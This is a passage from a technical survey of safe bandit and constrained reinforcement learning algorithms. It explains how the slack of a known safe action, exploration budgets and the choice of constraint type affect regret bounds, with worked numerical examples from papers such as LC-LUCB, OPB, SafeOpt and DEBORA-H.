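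The action with the largest slack isn't always a better choice. In the extended one-number example with actions between −1 and 1 and μ = 1/2, the best safe action is 2s if s is below 1/2. Action 0 then has slack s and a reward gap of 2s. Action −1 has much more slack, s + 1/2, but its reward gap is also larger, 1 + 2s. The ratio of reward gap to slack is 2 for both. An action with a slack of 0.1 and a reward gap of 0.05 would be more useful than either, because its ratio is 1/2.

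Gangrade and Saligrama prove a regret bound for their algorithm E-COLTS in which the factor in front of √T is 1 plus the ratio of an action's reward gap to its slack. The bound holds for every strictly safe action a, including the one that makes it smallest, which the learner doesn't have to know in advance. The bound also has a term of order d/Γ(a)⁴, where Γ(a) is the slack of a. This term doesn't grow with T beyond logarithmic factors, so an action with a low ratio but very little slack helps only in long runs. E-COLTS may break the safety limit while it learns, so the result doesn't settle whether regret must grow as slack shrinks when every round has to be safe.

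Work on a related problem suggests that a learner can stay safe in every round and still incur the loss from a weak start only once. *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) studies how to find the most effective of several drugs in as few trials as possible. Drug i has effect θᵢ and side effect μᵢ per unit of dose, and the side effect of every dose must stay below a limit γ. The experimenter knows one safe starting dose for each drug.

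If the limit restricts the dose of every drug, the number of trials needed is at least proportional to the sum, over all drugs i other than the best one, of

(1 + θ⋆²/μ⋆² + θᵢ²/μᵢ²)/Δᵢ².

The star marks the best drug, and Δᵢ is the difference between the largest safe effects of the two drugs. In an ordinary comparison of drugs at fixed doses, the numerator would be 1. The other two terms come from having to find each drug's limit. If both drugs have about 10 units of effect per unit of side effect, the numerator is about 201.

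The lower bound holds even for an experimenter who may use any safe dose from the first trial. Wang and colleagues nearly match it with an algorithm that raises the doses in stages as it certifies larger ones as safe. The starting dose, whose side effect is a₀μ, affects only a separate term in the algorithm's regret bound, and that term grows more slowly than any power of 1/(a₀μ).

However, a low starting dose differs from a small slack because its side effect is far below the limit. The difficulty is that the dose produces weak signals. The limit γ still affects the leading term, because the largest safe effects, and so the differences Δᵢ between drugs, shrink in proportion to γ.

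## What changes when the constraint need hold only in expectation?

A multi-armed bandit offers K unrelated actions, called arms. If every round must be safe, slack doesn't help in this problem. As Pacchiano and colleagues point out, pulling the known safe arm gives no information about the cost of any other arm. The learner can learn an arm's cost only by pulling it, which may break the limit. So even if the safe arm's cost is almost zero, the learner has to pull it in every round, and its regret grows in proportion to T whenever a better safe arm exists.

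In a linear bandit, the learner can start with a small step away from the safe action. When the actions are a list of separate arms, the learner can't take small steps, but it can pull an unknown arm with small probability. Safety in expectation allows this because the limit applies to the average cost over the learner's own randomization. More slack lets the learner pull unknown arms more often.

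### The exploration budget

Suppose that no arm has an expected cost above 1, the limit is τ, and the safe arm costs τ − s. The learner knows nothing about the other arms, so it has to allow for the possibility that each of them costs 1. If it pulls the safe arm with probability p and some other arm otherwise, its expected cost is at most p(τ − s) + (1 − p). This is within the limit if

p ≥ (1 − τ)/(1 − τ + s),

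which leaves a probability of s/(1 − τ + s) for unknown arms. With a limit of 0.3 and a slack of 0.1, the budget is 12.5%, or about 1,250 pulls in 10,000 rounds. With a slack of 0.01, it is 1.4%, or about 140 pulls.

The budget also depends on 1 − τ, the most by which an arm can exceed the limit. With a limit of 0.9 and a slack of 0.1, the learner can explore in half of all rounds. If the safe arm uses none of the limit, the slack and the budget both equal the limit.

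With several constraints, the smallest budget applies, and it doesn't always come from the constraint with the least slack. If the limits are 0.3 and 0.8 and the slacks are 0.1 and 0.05, the budgets are 12.5% and 20%, so the first constraint sets how much exploration is allowed even though it has twice the slack.

The budget grows as the learner gathers data. Once the learner has shown that an arm costs at most u, where u is above the limit τ, it can pull that arm with probability s/(u − τ + s). In the example with a limit of 0.3 and a slack of 0.1, lowering u from 1 to 0.5 raises this probability from 12.5% to about 33%. When u reaches the limit, the learner can pull the arm in every round.

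### A different target for regret

Under safety in expectation, regret compares the learner with the best safe strategy, where a strategy assigns a probability to each arm. This strategy can be much harder to match than the best safe arm. Suppose the safe arm costs 0.2 and earns nothing, a second arm costs 0.5 and earns 1, and the limit is 0.3. If every action must be safe, the learner can only pull the safe arm and earns nothing. If only the average must be safe, the best strategy pulls the second arm a third of the time and earns 1/3 per round on average. Two learners under these different constraints can therefore both have zero regret but earn very different amounts.

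The slack s now affects the target too. If an arm exceeds the limit by e and earns g more than the safe arm, the learner can play it with probability at most s/(e + s). Mixing the two arms therefore earns at most gs/(e + s) more than the safe arm alone. Dividing this maximum gain by the slack gives g/(e + s), which in the example never exceeds 5, however small the slack is. The ratio grows like 1/s only if some good arm is within the limit or just above it.

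### OPB

Pacchiano and colleagues' algorithm for this problem is OPB (optimism-pessimism bandit). For each arm a, it computes the average reward r̂ₐ and the average cost ĉₐ seen so far, and a width βₐ = √(2 log(1/δ′)/nₐ), where nₐ is the number of times it has pulled the arm and δ′ is a small error probability. In each round it chooses the probabilities πₐ that maximize

Σ πₐ(r̂ₐ + α_r βₐ) subject to Σ πₐ(ĉₐ + βₐ) ≤ τ.

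This is a linear program, and it always has a solution that uses at most two arms. The learner can therefore solve it by checking each arm and each pair of arms. With m constraints, there is always a solution that uses at most m + 1 arms.

As printed, OPB sets the width of an untried arm to zero, which makes no allowance for the arm's unknown cost. Assuming a cost of 1 for untried arms fixes this and gives exactly the budget derived above. Capping the upper estimate of every arm's cost at 1 also helps. With five arms, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, the width after one pull is about 5.5. Without the cap, the learner in the 12.5% example could then pull that arm less than 2% of the time.

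With α_r = 1 + 2(1 − r₀)/s, where r₀ is the safe arm's reward, OPB has regret of at most

(1 + 2(1 − r₀)/s) · (2√(2KT log(4KT/δ)) + 4√(T log(2/δ) log(4KT/δ)))

with probability at least 1 − δ. (The proof actually gives 2 in place of the first 1.) Up to logarithmic factors, this is of order (1 + (1 − r₀)/s)√(KT), so the slack factor is the same as for LC-LUCB. For five arms, a safe arm with no reward, a slack of 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound improves on the trivial one after about 1.8 million rounds.

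### Where the proof differs from the linear case

The proof again enlarges the reward bonus until the estimated reward of a mixture of the best strategy and the safe arm is at least the best strategy's true reward. In the linear case, this mixture has to be an available action, but here the learner makes it by tossing a biased coin, which works for any set of actions. OPLB, Pacchiano and colleagues' version for linear bandits, also places no condition on the shape of the action set, although each round may be computationally intractable.

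Adding up the confidence widths, the last step of the proof, is simpler for separate arms. An arm's width falls as one over the square root of its number of pulls, so its widths over n pulls sum to about 2√n, ignoring the logarithmic factor. The total over all K arms is largest when each gets T/K pulls, which gives 2√(KT). Treating the arms as the coordinates of a linear bandit would give K√T instead.

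Because the learner picks its arm at random, the regret in a round depends on the average width over all the arms it might have pulled, but it learns only about the arm it pulls. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far a sum of fair bets can drift from zero, implies that the sum of these average widths and the sum of the pulled arms' widths differ by at most order √T. This difference produces the second term in the bound.

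The same approach works when rewards and costs are nonlinear functions of the action. In that case the regret is of order

√(T E_r) + ((1 − r₀)/s)√(T E_c),

leaving out lower-order terms and the logarithms of the numbers of candidate functions. E_r and E_c are the eluder dimensions of the possible reward and cost functions. The slack multiplies only the second term, because this algorithm's extra bonus is proportional to its uncertainty about costs. A small slack therefore does less damage when costs follow a simple pattern, even if rewards are complicated.

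### Simulations

Pacchiano and colleagues ran OPB on a problem with four arms, with average rewards of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7 and average costs of 0, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. The first arm was the known safe one. As they lowered the cost limit from 0.8 to 0.2, the regret, averaged over ten runs, grew.

This is a cleaner test of slack than their simulation of LC-LUCB. The fourth arm is the best choice at every limit tested, so the reward gap stays at 0.6 while the slack falls from 0.8 to 0.2. But the lowest limit is the only one that the fourth arm exactly meets, and caution there reduces reward in every round. The increase in regret at a slack of 0.2 could therefore come from the smaller slack or from the fourth arm being exactly on the limit.

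They also drew random problems with 5, 10 and 20 arms and compared limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. They conclude that regret scales inversely with the slack, although three limits and ten problems per setting are too few to establish the exact rate.

### Policies that act over many steps

In a constrained Markov decision process, the learner acts for H steps in each episode, and its actions influence which states it reaches later. The constraint usually applies to a policy's expected total over an episode. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a drone that may briefly use a lot of energy but must not drain its battery.

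They require the expected total of some utility to be at least b. Their learner knows one safe policy and a number s > 0 such that the policy's expected utility is at least b + s, but it does not need to know the exact value. The number of states can be enormous, but d known features describe each state-action pair, and the transition probabilities are linear in these features.

With high probability, their algorithm OPSE-LCMDP satisfies the constraint in every episode, and its regret over T episodes is of order

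H⁴√(d⁵T)/s + d³H⁴/s² + H²√(d³T),

up to logarithmic factors. Halving the slack doubles the first term and quadruples the second.

The 1/s² term appears because the learner can't at first confirm from its own data that the safe policy is safe. In a bandit, the learner can use the safe action's known cost directly. But a policy's expected utility depends on transition probabilities the learner doesn't yet know, so at first every policy, including the safe one, may fail the constraint under the learner's pessimistic estimates. The learner then has to play the safe policy until it knows more.

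Kitamura and colleagues start with a linear bandit, where the learner plays the safe policy whenever its uncertainty about that policy's utility is more than s/2. As in the proof for LC-LUCB, the sum of the squared uncertainties is limited, so the number of such rounds is proportional to 1/s² and grows only logarithmically with T. For OPSE-LCMDP, the corresponding number of episodes is of order d³H⁴/s².

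In the remaining episodes, OPSE-LCMDP gives the pessimistic utility a weight λ relative to the reward. A larger weight generally makes the policy safer. The algorithm repeatedly halves the range of possible weights to find a small one whose policy still passes the pessimistic test. This takes about H steps, and the computation doesn't grow with the number of states.

The bound becomes useful only in very long runs. With ten features, ten steps per episode and a slack of 1 out of a possible total of 10, its first term falls below the trivial bound HT after about 100 billion episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm did much better in simulations, where its regret grew more slowly than T and it never violated the constraint.

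Kitamura and colleagues call the 1/s² term unavoidable, citing the lower bound of Pacchiano and colleagues, but leave open whether the factor 1/s in front of √T is necessary. The previous section showed that this factor is necessary if no policy has more slack than the known one. If another policy has much more slack, Zuo and Stradi's MA-OPS weakens the dependence on s in both terms.

For losses chosen by an adversary, *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* assumes that the learner knows a strictly safe policy and its exact costs. It argues that this is often realistic because many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that breaks no constraint. An earlier analysis of the algorithm S-OPS in this setting gave regret of order √T/s², and Zuo and Stradi prove √T/s for the same algorithm. At a slack of s = 0.1, the newer bound is 10 times smaller, ignoring constants.

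### Replicable bandits

Bollini, Genalti and colleagues (2026), in *Replicable Constrained Bandits*, use the exploration budget for a learner whose decisions must be reproducible. Two runs of a replicable algorithm on the same problem, with the same random seed but fresh data, choose the same strategy as each other in every round with probability at least 1 − q.

Their algorithm DEBORA-H rounds its estimates to a grid, so that small differences in the data usually make no difference to its choices. It also changes its strategy only when the number of pulls of some arm has doubled. At each change, it picks the most promising strategy that might be safe and mixes it with the known safe strategy. The initial weight on the safe strategy is (1 − τ)/(1 − τ + s), exactly as the budget requires. Later, an upper estimate of the candidate's cost, capped at 1, takes the place of the 1. (The paper defines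 the symbol for s in this formula as the safe strategy's cost, but the formula guarantees safety only if it stands for the slack.)

The learner knows the strategy with the largest slack and that strategy's costs, although Bollini and colleagues note that their results extend to any strictly safe strategy. With m constraints, the regret of DEBORA-H is of order

mK²√(KT) / (s(q − 2δ)),

up to logarithmic factors, plus a term that doesn't depend on T. The slack again appears to the first power. A variant that may break the limit, DEBORA-S, has no slack factor in its regret bound, but its cumulative violation can grow like √T.

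Reproducibility makes the confidence widths much larger, so the learner has to stay within its initial budget for longer. With five arms, one constraint, q = 0.1, δ = 0.01 and a run of a trillion rounds, the confidence width for an arm's estimated cost stays above 1 until the learner has pulled that arm about 2.4 billion times. With a budget of 12.5%, that many pulls take at least 19 billion rounds.

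### The harm a single action can do

The main objection to safety in expectation is that it permits individual unsafe actions. With a budget of 12.5%, the learner may pull an arm with cost 1 in one round out of eight, even though the limit is 0.3. The unsafe actions also continue after the learner has finished learning. In the two-arm example above, the best strategy pulls an arm with cost 0.5 in a third of all rounds, indefinitely.

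Whether a constraint that holds only in expectation is acceptable depends on whether safer rounds can make up for harmful ones. A company that sends notifications may care only about the total number of customers who opt out, so it wants to control an average. In a clinical trial, however, a patient who receives a harmful treatment is not helped by other patients receiving a safer one. Pacchiano and colleagues defend the weaker requirement by arguing that per-round safety often makes the learner too cautious to earn much reward.

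Per-round safety also limits only expected harm, so a treatment with few side effects on average can still injure one patient badly. But it does prevent the learner from choosing a treatment whose average side effects exceed the limit.

The budget also depends on a bound on harm. Liaw and Plaut (2026) observe in *Learning When Not to Learn* that guarantees of zero violation from a safe fallback generally assume that the violation in any one step is bounded and that the learner knows how much slack the fallback has. Together, these assumptions let the learner explore aggressively with some known probability.

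If an unknown arm can exceed the limit by as much as M, the budget is s/(M + s). With a slack s of 0.1, the budget is 12.5% when M is 0.7, about 1% when M is 10, and about one round in 10,000 when M is 1,000. Rescaling harm so that the worst case counts as 1 doesn't help, because it shrinks the slack by the same factor. If M has no upper bound, the budget is zero and the learner can't try an unknown arm.

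Liaw and Plaut prove a related result for a learner that sees an input in each round and then either abstains or acts. Abstaining earns 0. Acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, and the possible loss grows with the distance between the input and familiar ones. If the expected distance is infinite, there are problems in which a learner that acts in the first round regardless of the input has infinite expected regret. The same is true if it acts with any fixed positive probability, because an infinite expected loss multiplied by a positive probability is still infinite.

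Their own algorithm assumes instead that rewards change at a bounded rate as inputs become less familiar, and it explores only where the possible loss is tolerable. Safe linear bandits rely on a similar assumption, the bound S on the length of the cost vector, which makes small first steps safe even if actions further away would be disastrous. With separate arms, there is no measure of distance between actions, so a learner needs a limit on how bad an arm could be before trying it.

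## What if the slack is unknown, or zero?

LC-LUCB uses the slack s of the known safe action to set its reward bonus. A learner that knows the action is safe, but not how far below the limit it is, must first measure the slack, which takes about 1/s² rounds. If the slack is zero, the measurement never finishes, and in some problems no method gets the learner away from its starting action.

### Measuring the slack

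Pacchiano and colleagues let the learner play the safe action repeatedly and average its cost readings. With unit noise, the average ĉ after t plays is within

w = √(2 log(2T/δ)/t)

of the true cost c₀, with high probability for every t up to T. The learner stops as soon as

ĉ + 3w ≤ τ.

(The printed algorithm has log(1/δ) in the width, but the proof needs log(2T/δ), because the learner checks the condition after every play.)

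The true cost is at most ĉ + w, so when the learner stops, c₀ + 2w is at most τ and w is at most half the slack. The estimated slack τ − ĉ is then between s/2 and 3s/2. The learner must stop by the time w has fallen to s/4, because ĉ + 3w is then at most c₀ + 4w, which is at most τ. Solving for t shows that it plays the safe action between 8 log(2T/δ)/s² and 32 log(2T/δ)/s² times. Each play loses at most 1 − r₀, so the regret from measuring the slack is at most

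32 log(2T/δ) (1 − r₀)/s².

The table shows what this means in a run of a billion rounds with δ = 0.05.

| Slack s | 1/s² | Plays of the safe action before the learner stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 20,000 to 78,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 2 million to 7.8 million |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 200 million to 780 million |

These numbers are large, but they add little to the regret of any run long enough to be useful. Ignoring dimension and logarithms, LC-LUCB's regret bound is of order (1 − r₀)√T/s. This exceeds the regret from measuring the slack once √T is larger than 1/s, which is also roughly when LC-LUCB's bound starts to improve on the trivial one.

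### Using the estimate

After measuring the slack, the learner runs LC-LUCB with the data it has collected. Because it doesn't know c₀ exactly, it also has to estimate μ in the direction of the safe action. Pacchiano and colleagues set the ratio α_r/α_c to the estimate of 1 − r₀ divided by the estimated slack, and argue that this is correct up to constant factors. But their proof of optimism requires α_r − 1 to be at least (1 + α_c)(1 − r₀)/s. If the estimated ratio is below the true one, no choice of α_c satisfies this.

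A small change fixes the argument. When the learner stops, τ − ĉ − w is a lower bound on the slack, and it is at least s/2. The learner can put this lower bound into the usual formula for α_r, and use ĉ + w as an upper bound on the safe action's cost when it computes the pessimistic set. The bonus is then large enough, and at most twice what it would be if the slack were known.

Pacchiano and colleagues also make the learner wait until it has measured 1 − r₀ in the same way. This can take very long if the safe action is nearly optimal, for example on the order of 10,000 plays times a logarithm when r₀ = 0.99, even if the slack is large. The learner can skip this wait because, by the time it has measured the slack, its average reward is within s/2 of r₀, so its upper estimate of 1 − r₀ is too high by at most s. After division by the slack, this error adds at most 4 to α_r.

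With several constraints, each play of the safe action gives a reading of every cost, so the learner can measure all the slacks at once. The smallest slack determines how long this measurement takes.

### When the measurement never ends

If the slack is zero, c₀ equals τ. The average ĉ is then at least τ − w, so ĉ + 3w is at least τ + 2w, and the learner never stops measuring. It plays the safe action for the whole run, so its regret is T times the reward gap.

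The learner also can't detect this situation. As long as it hasn't stopped, it has only an upper bound of 4w on the slack. After a million plays in a run of a million rounds, 4w is about 0.024, so the slack could be 0.02 or zero.

This doesn't yet show that a learner with zero slack can do nothing, since it might have a better option than measuring the cost of its safe action.

### A safe action that gives no information

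Sridharan and Yoo give an example in which the learner has no such option. An action a is safe if f·a ≤ 0, where f is an unknown vector of length at most 1. The safe actions form a half-space whose edge passes through the origin, so about half of all actions are safe, but the learner knows only that the origin is safe.

Any other action a might be unsafe, because f·a is positive if f points in the same direction as a. The pessimistic set therefore contains only the origin. When the learner plays the origin, it observes f·0 plus noise. Since f·0 is zero for every f, this observation gives no information about f, and the confidence set stays the same regardless of the number of rounds or the noise level.

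Allowing a small probability of failure doesn't help much either. While the learner stays at the origin, its readings look the same whether the true vector is f or −f. Its first step away breaks the limit in one of these two cases, unless it moves exactly along the edge. So the probabilities of a violation in the two cases add up to the probability that the learner ever leaves. If each may be at most δ, the learner leaves with probability at most 2δ. With δ = 0.05, it stays at the origin for the entire run with probability at least 0.9.

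Always playing the origin can make regret grow in proportion to T. Suppose the actions form a disk of radius 1 and the loss is y·a for a fixed vector y of length 1. If −y is safe, it is the best action and has loss −1. If it isn't, the best safe action lies on the edge of the safe half-space. Averaged over all directions of f, the best safe loss is about −0.82, while the origin has loss 0. The learner's regret therefore averages about 0.82 per round.

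Apart from the starting action, this is an easy problem. The constraint and the losses are linear, so if the limit were some b > 0 instead of zero, the shrinking methods described earlier would achieve regret of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

The learner also wouldn't be stuck if it only had to be safe in expectation. It could toss a fair coin to choose between a and −a. Their costs cancel, so the expected cost is zero for every f, which is exactly at the limit, and every play gives a reading that depends on f. Sridharan and Yoo don't discuss this option. With unrelated arms, the learner has no arm whose cost is certain to cancel that of an unknown arm, and an exploration budget computed from zero slack is zero.

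### Safe sets that cannot grow

Sridharan and Yoo generalize the example in their Proposition 4.6, for a loss function that is the same in every round. Suppose a set P* of actions meets these conditions:

- Every action in P* is safe.
- For every action a outside P*, the learner's class contains a constraint function that agrees with the true one everywhere on P* but makes a unsafe.
- The best action in P* has a loss at least c* higher than the best safe action.

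Then any learner that guarantees safety in every round has regret of at least c*T.

To prove this, Sridharan and Yoo give the learner all of P* as its initial safe set, which can only help it. By playing actions in P*, the learner can at best find out the exact value of the constraint everywhere in P*. Even then, it can't be sure that any particular action outside P* is safe, so it has to stay in P*.

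In the half-space example, P* contains only the origin, but it can be much larger. Suppose the actions form a disk and the learner knows that every action on the horizontal line through the center is safe. For every a on this line, both a and −a are safe, so the learner knows that all of these infinitely many actions have cost exactly zero. The edge of the half-space must therefore run along the line. But the learner doesn't know whether the upper or the lower half of the disk is safe, so it can't leave the line.

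The actions in P* also don't need to be close to the limit. In a bandit with unrelated arms and per-round safety, the known safe arm alone can form such a set, even if its cost is far below the limit. Having no slack and having no way to expand the safe set are therefore different problems, although they coincide in the half-space example.

The proposition is too strong for learners that may fail with a small probability. Suppose there are 1,000 actions outside P*, all safe and equally good, and for each of them the learner's class contains a function that makes only that action unsafe. A learner that picks one of the 1,000 at random and plays it in every round breaks the limit with probability at most 0.001, whichever function is true. It satisfies a safety requirement with δ = 0.05 and has no regret. The proposition does hold if the learner plays only actions that it can certify as safe.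 The half-space example still works for learners that may fail, because in one of its two cases the probability of a violation is at least half the probability of leaving.

### What Theorem 4.7 adds

Sridharan and Yoo's general algorithm turns each proposal into a safe action, and κ* measures the loss it gives up per unit of information. Their Theorem 4.7 shows that some such exchange of loss for information is necessary. It uses the quantity

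V_κ = (expected loss of the safe play − expected loss of the proposal) − κ × (expected width of the safe play).

If V_κ is positive, the learner gives up more than κ in loss for each unit of information. By the theorem, if there is some κ > 0 for which the average of V_κ over the rounds tends to a positive number for every possible map from proposals to safe plays, then no learner that guarantees safety in every round can have regret that grows more slowly than T.

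The theorem has several assumptions:

- The loss function is fixed, and the learner knows it and the loss of the best safe action.
- The noise is standard normal.
- The eluder dimension is finite at every level of accuracy.
- Every unsafe action has exactly the same loss as the best safe action.

The last assumption is artificial. It means an unsafe proposal can't have a lower loss than the best safe action, so a learner that falls short of its proposals also falls short of the best safe action.

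The proof uses a learner that always plays the certified action with the largest width, unless some certified action is within c* of the optimum. No such action ever appears, because playing it from then on would push the average of V_κ below c*. The learner therefore keeps exploring, and because the eluder dimension is finite, in the limit it knows the constraint exactly on every action it has ever certified. These actions form a set P* that can't grow, so the proposition applies.

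The theorem gives no lower bound for a run of a particular length, because the uncertainty disappears only in the limit. In the one-number example with μ = s, the learner certifies actions closer and closer to 1, and it can choose its plays so that the average of V_κ tends to zero, so the theorem doesn't apply no matter how small s is. Yet a slack below about 1/√T still makes the learner lose a fixed share of the reward for the whole run. The theorem can therefore identify problems that are impossible to learn, but it doesn't show that regret must grow in proportion to κ*.

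### When zero slack does no harm

LC-LUCB's regret bound goes to infinity as the slack goes to zero, but that alone doesn't show that the regret is large. If s = 0 in the one-number example and the learner knows that μ is positive, action 0 is the only safe action. The learner plays it in every round and has no regret, even though the bound is infinite.

In other problems, the learner can improve on its starting action because it knows how to change that action to get more slack. Suppose costs are linear, the limit τ is positive, and the known safe action x₀ costs exactly τ. Then x₀/2 costs τ/2, and if that action is available, the learner can use it as its known safe action, with a slack of τ/2. Similarly, a doctor whose patient is on the highest dose that meets a limit on side effects can lower the dose first and experiment from there.

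A rough idea of the direction of f is enough to find an action with positive slack. In the half-space example, suppose f has length 1 and the learner knows that it is within an angle φ of some direction u. The action −u then has a slack of at least cos φ, which is 0.5 at 60 degrees, about 0.17 at 80 degrees, and zero only at 90 degrees.

A learner that observes the gradient of the constraint can work out for itself which direction leads away from the limit. The gradient of a linear constraint is f, so one exact reading at the origin is enough. If each coordinate of a reading has noise of standard deviation σ, the average of n readings is off by about σ√(d/n). The learner then needs roughly dσ²/‖f‖² readings to be confident of the direction.

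The same idea works for a curved constraint g(x) ≤ 0 whose gradient changes at a rate of at most L. From a point on the limit, a step of length ‖∇g‖/L against the gradient gives a slack of at least ‖∇g‖²/(2L), provided the step stays within the available actions. With a gradient of length 1 and L = 2, the slack is at least 0.25. If the constraint is convex and its gradient is zero at a point on the limit, no action has any slack, so Slater's condition fails.

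A learner could also get the gradient from exact constraint values at neighboring points, as in the multi-point algorithm of Hutchinson and Alizadeh. But a learner at the constraint limit may not know of any safe neighboring points, so it needs to observe the gradient directly.

Zero slack is also harmless if the learner already knows the constraint. For example, a dose of zero has no slack under the constraint that doses can't be negative, but the learner doesn't have to explore to discover that constraint. With several constraints, the learner should therefore compute the smallest slack over only the ones it doesn't know. It can use the known ones to define the action set. Including them in the minimum could make the regret bound infinite for an easy problem.

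### Seeing the whole constraint after each round

In the slowly changing problem that Hamoud and colleagues study, the first action may have no slack. The learner sees the whole constraint function after one round, so it can then move away from the constraint limit.

After the learner sees the first constraint g₁, it chooses a second action x₂ with g₁(x₂) + ε ≤ 0, where ε is the most the constraint can change per round. Then g₂(x₂) ≤ g₁(x₂) + ε ≤ 0, so x₂ is safe. Such an action exists whenever ε is at most ρ, the slack that some action is assumed to have in every round.

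In the half-space example with ε = 0, whether the learner can leave the origin depends on the feedback. If it sees only a noisy cost for the action it plays, it never leaves. If it sees the whole constraint function after the first round, then from the second round on it knows f and can play the safe action that minimizes the previous round's loss.

Hamoud and colleagues' less compute-intensive algorithm, which only adjusts a multiplier λ on the constraint in each round, has to move away from the limit more carefully. If the action it would choose with the current λ breaks the tightened limit, the algorithm raises λ, and otherwise it lowers λ. The increase must be large enough to make the next action safe in a single step, while the decrease must be small enough to keep it safe. No single step size meets both requirements, so the algorithm uses a large one for increases and a small one for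 decreases. With less slack, the step size for increases must be larger, growing as 1/ρ² for linear constraints and as fast as 1/ρ³ for curved ones when ρ is small.

For strongly convex losses, the regret bound given earlier applies to both algorithms. It grows with V_f, the total change in the losses, and with the total change in the constraints, which can be as large as εT. If ε stays fixed as T grows, the bound is proportional to T, so sublinear regret requires slower changes in longer runs. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, the guarantees are weaker:

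- (V_f + εT)^(1/3) T^(2/3) for the algorithm that solves the constrained problem in every round.
- (V_f + εT)^(1/7) T^(6/7) for the cheaper one.

### How SafeOpt expands its safe set

In many applications, the learner doesn't know the form of the constraint, only that similar actions have similar costs. In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) developed SafeOpt, an algorithm for this situation, and tested it on movie recommendations and therapeutic spinal cord stimulation. A Gaussian process is a probability model for unknown functions that gives the learner an estimate and a confidence width at every action, including untried ones. The learner starts with a "seed" of one or more actions known to be safe.

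The safe set grows through a bound L on how fast the constraint can change with distance. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) uses this rule in SafeOpt-MC, a version for several constraints. The learner certifies a new action a if, for each constraint, it has already certified some action z with

(lower confidence bound on the slack of z) ≥ L × (distance between z and a).

The learner never knows the slack of z exactly, so it works to some accuracy ε. Once the confidence width at z is at most ε, the lower bound is at least Γ(z) − ε, where Γ(z) is the true slack. The learner can then certify every action within a distance of

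(Γ(z) − ε)/L.

This rule allows no step from a seed whose slack is smaller than ε. If the slack is larger, the learner can step to new actions, from which further steps may be possible. The ε-reachable set is the set of all actions the learner can reach by repeating these steps.

The one-number example shows how this set depends on the slack. Let μ = s = 0.1, so that every action from 0 to 1 is safe and action x has slack 0.1(1 − x). Let L = 1 and ε = 0.02. Each step covers a tenth of the remaining distance to 0.8, where the slack equals ε, so the first step goes from 0 to 0.08 and the second to 0.152. The learner needs ten steps to get past 0.5 and never gets beyond 0.8, although action 1 is safe and optimal. In general, the reachable set ends at 1 − ε/s, so with ε = 0.1 it contains only the seed.

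This learner learns less from each reading than LC-LUCB does, because it can't assume that the cost is linear. A certificate extends only as far as the measured slack allows.

The learner can choose a smaller ε, but it then needs more measurements. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) applies the same kind of rule to an agent that moves between states and must also be able to return safely. It proves that the agent covers the reachable set within t measurements if

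t/(β_t γ_t) ≥ 8N / (ε² log(1 + 1/σ²)).

Here N is the number of states that the algorithm could reach with perfect accuracy, σ is the noise level, β_t sets the width of the confidence intervals, and γ_t is how much t measurements can reveal about the function. Since ε must be smaller than the seed's slack s, the number of measurements this guarantee requires grows at least as fast as 1/s². With σ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 4,600 for each reachable state. If the slack is zero, no ε allows a first step.

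Sui and colleagues prove that SafeOpt converges to the best action it can reach safely, which may be much worse than the best safe action. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) uses a similar target, the best action in the set reached by repeating the expansion step from the seed without limit. If the only seed has zero slack, this set contains only that seed, so the learner has reached the target before the first round. Its regret against the best safe action can still grow in proportion to T.

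The best safe action can be out of reach even when the seed has plenty of slack. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) points out that this happens if the safe region around the optimum is separate from the one around the seed, because the learner can't cross the unsafe actions in between by small certified steps. The paper avoids this problem by assuming a richer set of seeds, whose measurements give information about the constraint in every direction. In more than one dimension, a single seed can't satisfy this assumption, however large its slack.

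## What can be learned when no action is certified safe?

Suppose a learner has two actions, A and B, and knows only that exactly one breaks the limit. It has no cost readings before the first round, so it plays A with the same probability p whichever action is safe. It breaks the limit with probability 1 − p if A is safe and with probability p if B is safe. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. No learner can therefore guarantee safety with probability 1 − δ in both cases if δ is below 1/2. With K actions of which only one is safe, the first choice breaks the limit with probability at least 1 − 1/K for at least one possible identity of the safe action.

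Liaw and Plaut describe a harsher version, the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which one action has unbounded positive reward and the other unbounded negative reward. The learner can only guess which is which, and no later action is guaranteed to make up for a bad guess.

When the harm is bounded, the learner also gets a reading from its first choice, and after enough readings it knows which action is safe. So the argument rules out a guarantee of no violations, but not a guarantee that violations will be small or few. A learner that must avoid violations altogether needs more information to tell the two cases apart.

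### Safe actions that come with the model

Some papers that claim to need no known safe action make assumptions that imply one. *Safety by Design* states that its algorithm does not need to know an initial safe action in advance. In its model, a patient with features X receives a dose α between 0 and 1, and the cost is g(α)(μ·X + noise), where g is a known increasing function with g(0) = 0. A dose of zero therefore costs zero, and since the cost limit τ is positive, that dose is safe with slack τ.

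The paper says so itself, and it also derives a range of doses that are safe in the first round:

g(α) ≤ τ / (κ₂√(2 log(1/δ)) + κ₃κ₄).

Here κ₂ is the noise level and κ₃κ₄ bounds the size of μ·X. With τ = 0.5, κ₂ = κ₃κ₄ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the learner can start with any dose for which g(α) is at most about 0.145. Under this claim, nobody has to supply a safe action separately, because the model already contains one. The paper's regret bound still grows as 1/τ.

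A small change to the model would remove this safe action. If patients have some symptoms without treatment, the cost also has an unknown part b that doesn't depend on the dose. A dose of zero then has cost b, which may be over the limit.

A problem has a hidden certificate if some action meets the limit for every parameter value that the assumptions allow. The two-action problem above has no such action.

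### Playing any action that might be safe

If slowly accumulating violations are acceptable, the learner can replace the pessimistic set with the optimistic set, which contains every action that is safe under at least one plausible constraint. In each round, the DOSLB algorithm from *Doubly-Optimistic Play for Safe Linear Bandits* (Chen, Gangrade and Saligrama, 2022) plays the action in this set with the highest optimistic reward. Gangrade and Saligrama call the method DOSS.

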